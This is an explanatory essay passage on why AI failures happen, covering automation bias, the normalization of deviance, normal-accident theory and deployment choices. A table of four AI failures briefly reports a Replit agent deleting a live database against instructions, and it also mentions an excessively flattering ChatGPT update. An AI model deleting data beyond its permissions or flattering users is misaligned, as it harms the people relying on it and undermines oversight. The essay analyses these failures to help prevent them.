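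Better AI can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI system errs in 4% of cases and its checkers catch 60% of the errors, so 1.6% of cases have an uncaught error. A later version errs in only 2% of cases, but by then the checkers trust it more and catch only 20% of the errors. Uncaught errors still affect 1.6% of cases, even though the system's error rate has halved.

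Companies can improve oversight, though. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on similar cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a colored warning light for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The lights were based on ratings from three other language models, so they may work less well on errors that all the models tend to make.

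Motivation and effort also affect whether people catch AI errors. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that when Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave immediate feedback, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when each correction took extra work.

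Training may help, but the evidence is weaker. Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and found less automation bias among them than among 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had volunteered and differed from the public in many ways besides training. People can also trust a system too little. In 1988, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

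These trials also suggest that any hospital or law firm could test human review before relying on it, by planting known errors and counting how many the staff catch. Human review is part of the system, and its reliability is usually much easier to measure than the rare faults of a large model.

### Known faults and competitive pressure

An organization can also release a system with a fault it already knows about. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the dangers before past technological disasters, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. They reject the common belief that these disasters were freak accidents.

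The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

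A lack of disasters is some evidence of safety, so *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) goes slightly too far in calling that inference logically invalid. But the managers who approved Challenger's final launch had very little such evidence. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster, which by the rule of three is consistent with losing as many as one flight in eight. The earlier launches had also taken place in warmer weather, so they were even weaker evidence that this one would be safe.

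Barkett and colleagues identify three other conditions that let known problems persist. Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle. Information about risks doesn't reach the people who decide. Regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that pushed the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor, and it caused two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Engineers could work out that one sensor might fail without billions of test flights.

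The evidence for AI companies is more indirect. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that products came before safety, and to companies that write, test and enforce their own safety policies. In a mild example of an ignored warning, OpenAI released an excessively flattering ChatGPT update despite some expert testers' doubts.

Disasters are also a biased sample. Investigators search the records after an accident and usually find a warning, but nobody does this after the many occasions when managers ignored a warning and nothing happened. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how this kind of drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. To estimate that, researchers would need a company's full list of safety objections, including those that turned out to be wrong.

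### Accidents without a faulty part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people design and run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee or understand at the time, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings kept the operators from understanding what was happening in the reactor.

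Perrow also thought that such systems place conflicting demands on an organization. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds quickly in the same way, but complex interactions require people on the spot to decide for themselves. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarize the theory, a large organization can't do both.

If this is right, verifying each component separately won't prevent these accidents. Waymo's school bus fault came from two features that caused trouble only in combination. During San Francisco's power cut, each car sent requests for help as Waymo had intended, but the combined requests overwhelmed its staff. Proving that each car followed its rules would not have revealed the problem. Testing the whole fleet in a simulated power cut might have, but only if someone had thought to run that test.

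Other researchers asked why some organizations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* describes how this research began with studies of groups that ran complex, risky operations under time pressure but were "nearly error free" in the best cases. Aircraft carriers became a standard example. These high-reliability organizations train constantly, often in simulations, and treat small irregularities as warnings. They avoid Perrow's dilemma by setting goals centrally and letting people on the spot make decisions.

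Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering time. An organization may start out careful and then gradually abandon its procedures because shortcuts seem to work. It gets by until an emergency demands close coordination that its staff no longer practice. The researchers also argue, against Perrow, that an inevitable accident hardly matters if it will take longer to happen than the system will be in use. Perrow's theory, like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's claim that every AI will eventually fail, is limited because it doesn't give a rate.

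The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues are dissatisfied with both theories. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the lessons of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A related paper, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), faults the debate for confusing reliability with safety. A robotaxi that stops every time it is unsure is reliable in one sense, but it can still be unsafe, for example if it blocks a fire engine.

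High-reliability methods may also be hard to apply to AI. Aircraft carrier crews can practice the same procedures for years on equipment that changes slowly, but a developer may replace an AI agent's model just after the person supervising the agent has learned where it tends to go wrong.

### How much depends on deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give even more weight to decisions about how people use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but normal technologies. They distinguish what a model can do from how reliably it does it, and expect safety-critical industries to adopt AI slowly. An unreliable model does little harm until somebody uses it for something important. On this view, the amount of harm depends largely on the choices of the organizations that deploy AI and the rules they have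 to follow.

California's freeway ban on Waymo, for example, stopped the cars from entering closed freeway lanes in the state, even though Waymo had not yet fixed the fault. The guidance that discourages utilities from letting AI control equipment directly works similarly.

But institutions can slow the spread of AI only where they control who uses it. A hospital or power company can refuse to buy a system, but courts had no such choice about chatbots, because anyone preparing a lawsuit could start using one immediately. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, credits Narayanan and Kapoor with good points about reliability and slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact. If the reply is right, regulators may have less time to learn from small failures than they had with electricity.

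### Four failures, and what would have prevented them

One way to compare these explanations is to take a particular failure and ask whether anyone knew about the weakness or could easily have found it.

| Failure | Known or easy to find beforehand? | What might have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | Not before the September 2025 update; known by the time of later violations | At first, a better test of the update; later, keeping cars away from schools at busy times |
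| Two patients had strokes after surgery with TruDi | Unclear, because no public evidence shows that the AI played a part | Unknown |
| Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with false citations | Yes, the problem had been famous since 2023 | Looking up every citation |
| A Replit agent deleted a live database | Yes, developers knew that models sometimes ignore instructions | Permissions that ruled out deletion |

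Only the first school bus violations clearly fit the argument that developers can't find faults before release, and even then Waymo could have found the fault by simulating a car waiting behind a bus. The later violations happened after Waymo, NHTSA and the schools knew about the problem, and Waymo chose to keep driving near schools at busy times.

Four cases can't show how common each cause is, and hindsight makes faults look easier to find than they were. Hindsight is less of a concern for the false citations and the deleted database, because the relevant precautions were standard well before AI. Lawyers have always had to check their citations, and database administrators have long restricted who can delete live data.

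The difficulty of verification also contributed to those two failures. If developers could guarantee that a model never invents a case or disobeys an instruction, nobody would need the precautions. Each failure required both an unreliable model and a decision to rely on it without an adequate check, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. For law firms and software companies, changing the decision was much easier than making the model reliable.

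Organizational pressure also has more influence when verification is weak. Suppose a company would accept a failure rate of one in 10,000 for a new model, but tests show only that the rate is between one in 100 and one in 100,000. Given the same evidence, a manager who requires proof of safety will delay the release, while one who requires proof of danger will approve it. If the tests had shown a rate close to one in 100,000, both would have approved the model. Before the Challenger launch, according to Barkett and colleagues, schedule pressure had shifted the burden of proof onto the engineers who wanted to wait.

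The history of aviation suggests that the difficulty of verification can't explain a growing number of failures by itself. Flying became much safer even though nobody could show by testing that airliner software met its reliability target. Regulators and manufacturers responded with backups, conservative designs and careful investigation of accidents. AI systems are harder to verify, but developers and their customers still choose how much to rely on systems they can't verify.

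Incident databases could help measure how often each explanation applies. For every malfunction, investigators could record when the developer or operator first had evidence of the weakness, and what resources it would have taken to find it earlier. Hoffmann's 89 AI failures would be a good place to start.
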